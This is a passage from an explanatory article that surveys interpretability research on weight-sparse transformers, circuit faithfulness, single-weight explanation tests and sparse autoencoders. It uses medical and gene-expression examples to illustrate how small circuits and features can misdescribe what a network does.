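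Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a log loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

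The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues used a more complex circuit to make predictions they could test. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in a comment would raise it. Both changes made the full model give wrong answers, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, which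 the researchers call "only a proxy for interpretability". They needed about a day to work out each of three circuits, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple.

Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

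In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three English-language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits again, but some of the circuits didn't do what the full network did. In one task, the model had to finish sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the first person named, in this case "her". Because the two people in the sentences used to find the circuit were always of opposite genders, a circuit could succeed by using the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender.

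Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that met the target. Many of these circuits failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right for 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using the first name. In the search data, the second person's gender perfectly predicted the first person's, just as one creatinine column can predict its duplicate, and the search often kept the second person's gender instead of the first's.

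The search could also find a circuit for a meaningless task. When Drori made "is" the correct word after male names and "when" the correct word after female ones, about 30 neurons and other components were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. Switching off thousands of components in the right combination can apparently produce behaviour that the full network never had.

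Drori blames the search, not the training of sparse networks. The search also set unused components to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but, as Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. An auditor who receives a small circuit should test it on cases where normally correlated inputs diverge, such as patients with high urea and normal creatinine.

### Testing one weight at a time

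*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) presents a test that doesn't require a circuit or a task. It checks whether a short description is enough to identify when a single weight matters.

The researchers set one non-zero weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. They show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short computer functions, each describing where the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checks only whether the current word is "import" or "from".

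To score a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the average log loss by 0.00040, but keeping it where the description applies limits the rise to 0.00004. The description then recovers 90% of the effect. The researchers also test the reverse, keeping the weight only where the description doesn't apply. If that recovers 10%, the score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, which is again 90%. A weight passes if its description scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text, since a description that applied everywhere would score 100% for any weight.

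The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new text samples and requires a reliably high average. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
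| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and learned from the same stories. The share that passed the strictest test was about six times as high in the sparse model. The other two models learned from different text, so the gap between them could have other causes. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the rates in the last column.

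Weights with a large effect did better. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the average loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The other three quarters or so lacked a reliable short description. Some of them may have a role that is hard to describe in terms of nearby words, which the descriptions rely on, such as "inside an open quotation".

Dense models had very few weights with such a large effect. These models seem to spread each job over many weights, so removing one at a time changes little and gives the language model little to describe. Those weights could still have a large effect together, as in the earlier example of 200 small weights.

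Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as trivially interpretable when they conclude that the great majority of weights in sparse models have an explanation. But about 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero, so the share would be about 99% even if nobody could explain any of the rest. The 15% figure is far more informative. A zero weight means only that one part of the network has no direct connection to another, and information can still travel between them through other neurons.

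Even a weight that passes isn't fully understood, because the test establishes when the weight matters but not what the network does with it. The researchers sampled only the layers between attention steps. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A hospital could use the test to compare two networks, but a 15% pass rate wouldn't be enough to approve one.

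### Sparse autoencoders and merged concepts

Researchers can also look for sparsity in an existing dense network. When a network processes an input, its neurons produce a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts this list into a much longer list of features, almost all zero for any one input. It then rebuilds the original activations from the few features that are active. It is trained to rebuild the activations accurately, while either a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features low. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and hope each one matches a single concept.

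When concepts are correlated, an autoencoder can learn a feature that mixes them. Suppose it can learn only one feature, and the network represents kidney disease and anaemia as two separate patterns of size 1. Anaemia occurs only in patients with kidney disease, and affects a fifth of them. If the feature represents kidney disease alone, the squared error is 1 for patients with anaemia and 0 for the others with kidney disease, an average of 0.20 across both groups. If the feature also includes a fifth of the anaemia pattern, the errors are 0.64 and 0.04, and the average falls to 0.16. Training therefore favours the mixture, though a reader would probably label it "kidney disease".

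Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found such mixtures in simulations and in autoencoders trained on real language models. Concepts that tend not to occur together also mixed, with a minus sign. On Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, the mixing was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer. No autoencoder they tested avoided it completely, even with 65,536 features.

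Adding features can cause the opposite problem, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for American cities might stay inactive for New York and Detroit because each has its own feature. A reader who saw a zero for "American city" would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't recognised New York as an American city. Chanin and colleagues explain that this error gets worse as an autoencoder gets wider, so changing the width tends to reduce one error and increase the other.

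The number of active features also affects whether an autoencoder recovers the right concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) simulated a network with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active features recovered all the concepts correctly. With 18, many features were correct but others were mixtures of concepts, and with 5, every feature was affected. In a smaller simulation with 2 concepts active on average, lowering the number of active features to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing.

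Developers usually compare autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild the activations at a given level of sparsity. In the simulation with 50 concepts, a developer using this comparison would choose the trained autoencoder over one that the researchers built from the correct concepts. With 5 active features, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88.

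In two real language models, autoencoders detected known concepts best with around 200 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many publicly available autoencoders have fewer than 100, and concluded that most are too sparse. They suggest checking how similar the features' patterns are, since features that mix the same concepts resemble each other. In a simulation, average similarity was lowest at the correct number of active features. In real models, it was sometimes almost flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. They consider the check most useful for models in fields such as biology, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to test against.

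Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether a separate autoencoder is always necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that using ordinary neurons from the layers between attention steps gives as sparse a description of a language model's calculations as using an autoencoder's features.

### An autoencoder for bone marrow cells

In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that summarises the gene activity of a human bone marrow cell in 20 numbers. The autoencoder had 10,000 features, of which 5,318 were ever active. An average of 185.7 were active in each cell, so about 97% of the 5,318 were zero for a typical cell. But a biologist would have about nine times as many active features to read as numbers in the original summary.

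Some features made biological sense. One became more active as cells developed into red blood cells. When Schuster raised it to its maximum in immature red blood cells and certain immune cells, the genes whose predicted activity changed were linked to processes such as gas transport and ion balance. The feature was also moderately active in some immune cells without intervention. Schuster interprets it as a process that several cell types share. It could also be a mixture of correlated processes, and knowing which cells activate it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

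Schuster also ran simulations in which the true causes of gene activity were known. The autoencoder's features closely matched the simulated gene counts and the variables that directly produced them, but no single feature matched the original causes. On this test, the autoencoder did not significantly outperform principal component analysis and two other standard methods for summarising correlated data. Schuster thinks the autoencoder's advantage is that it can suggest unknown features and let researchers change one feature to see what happens.
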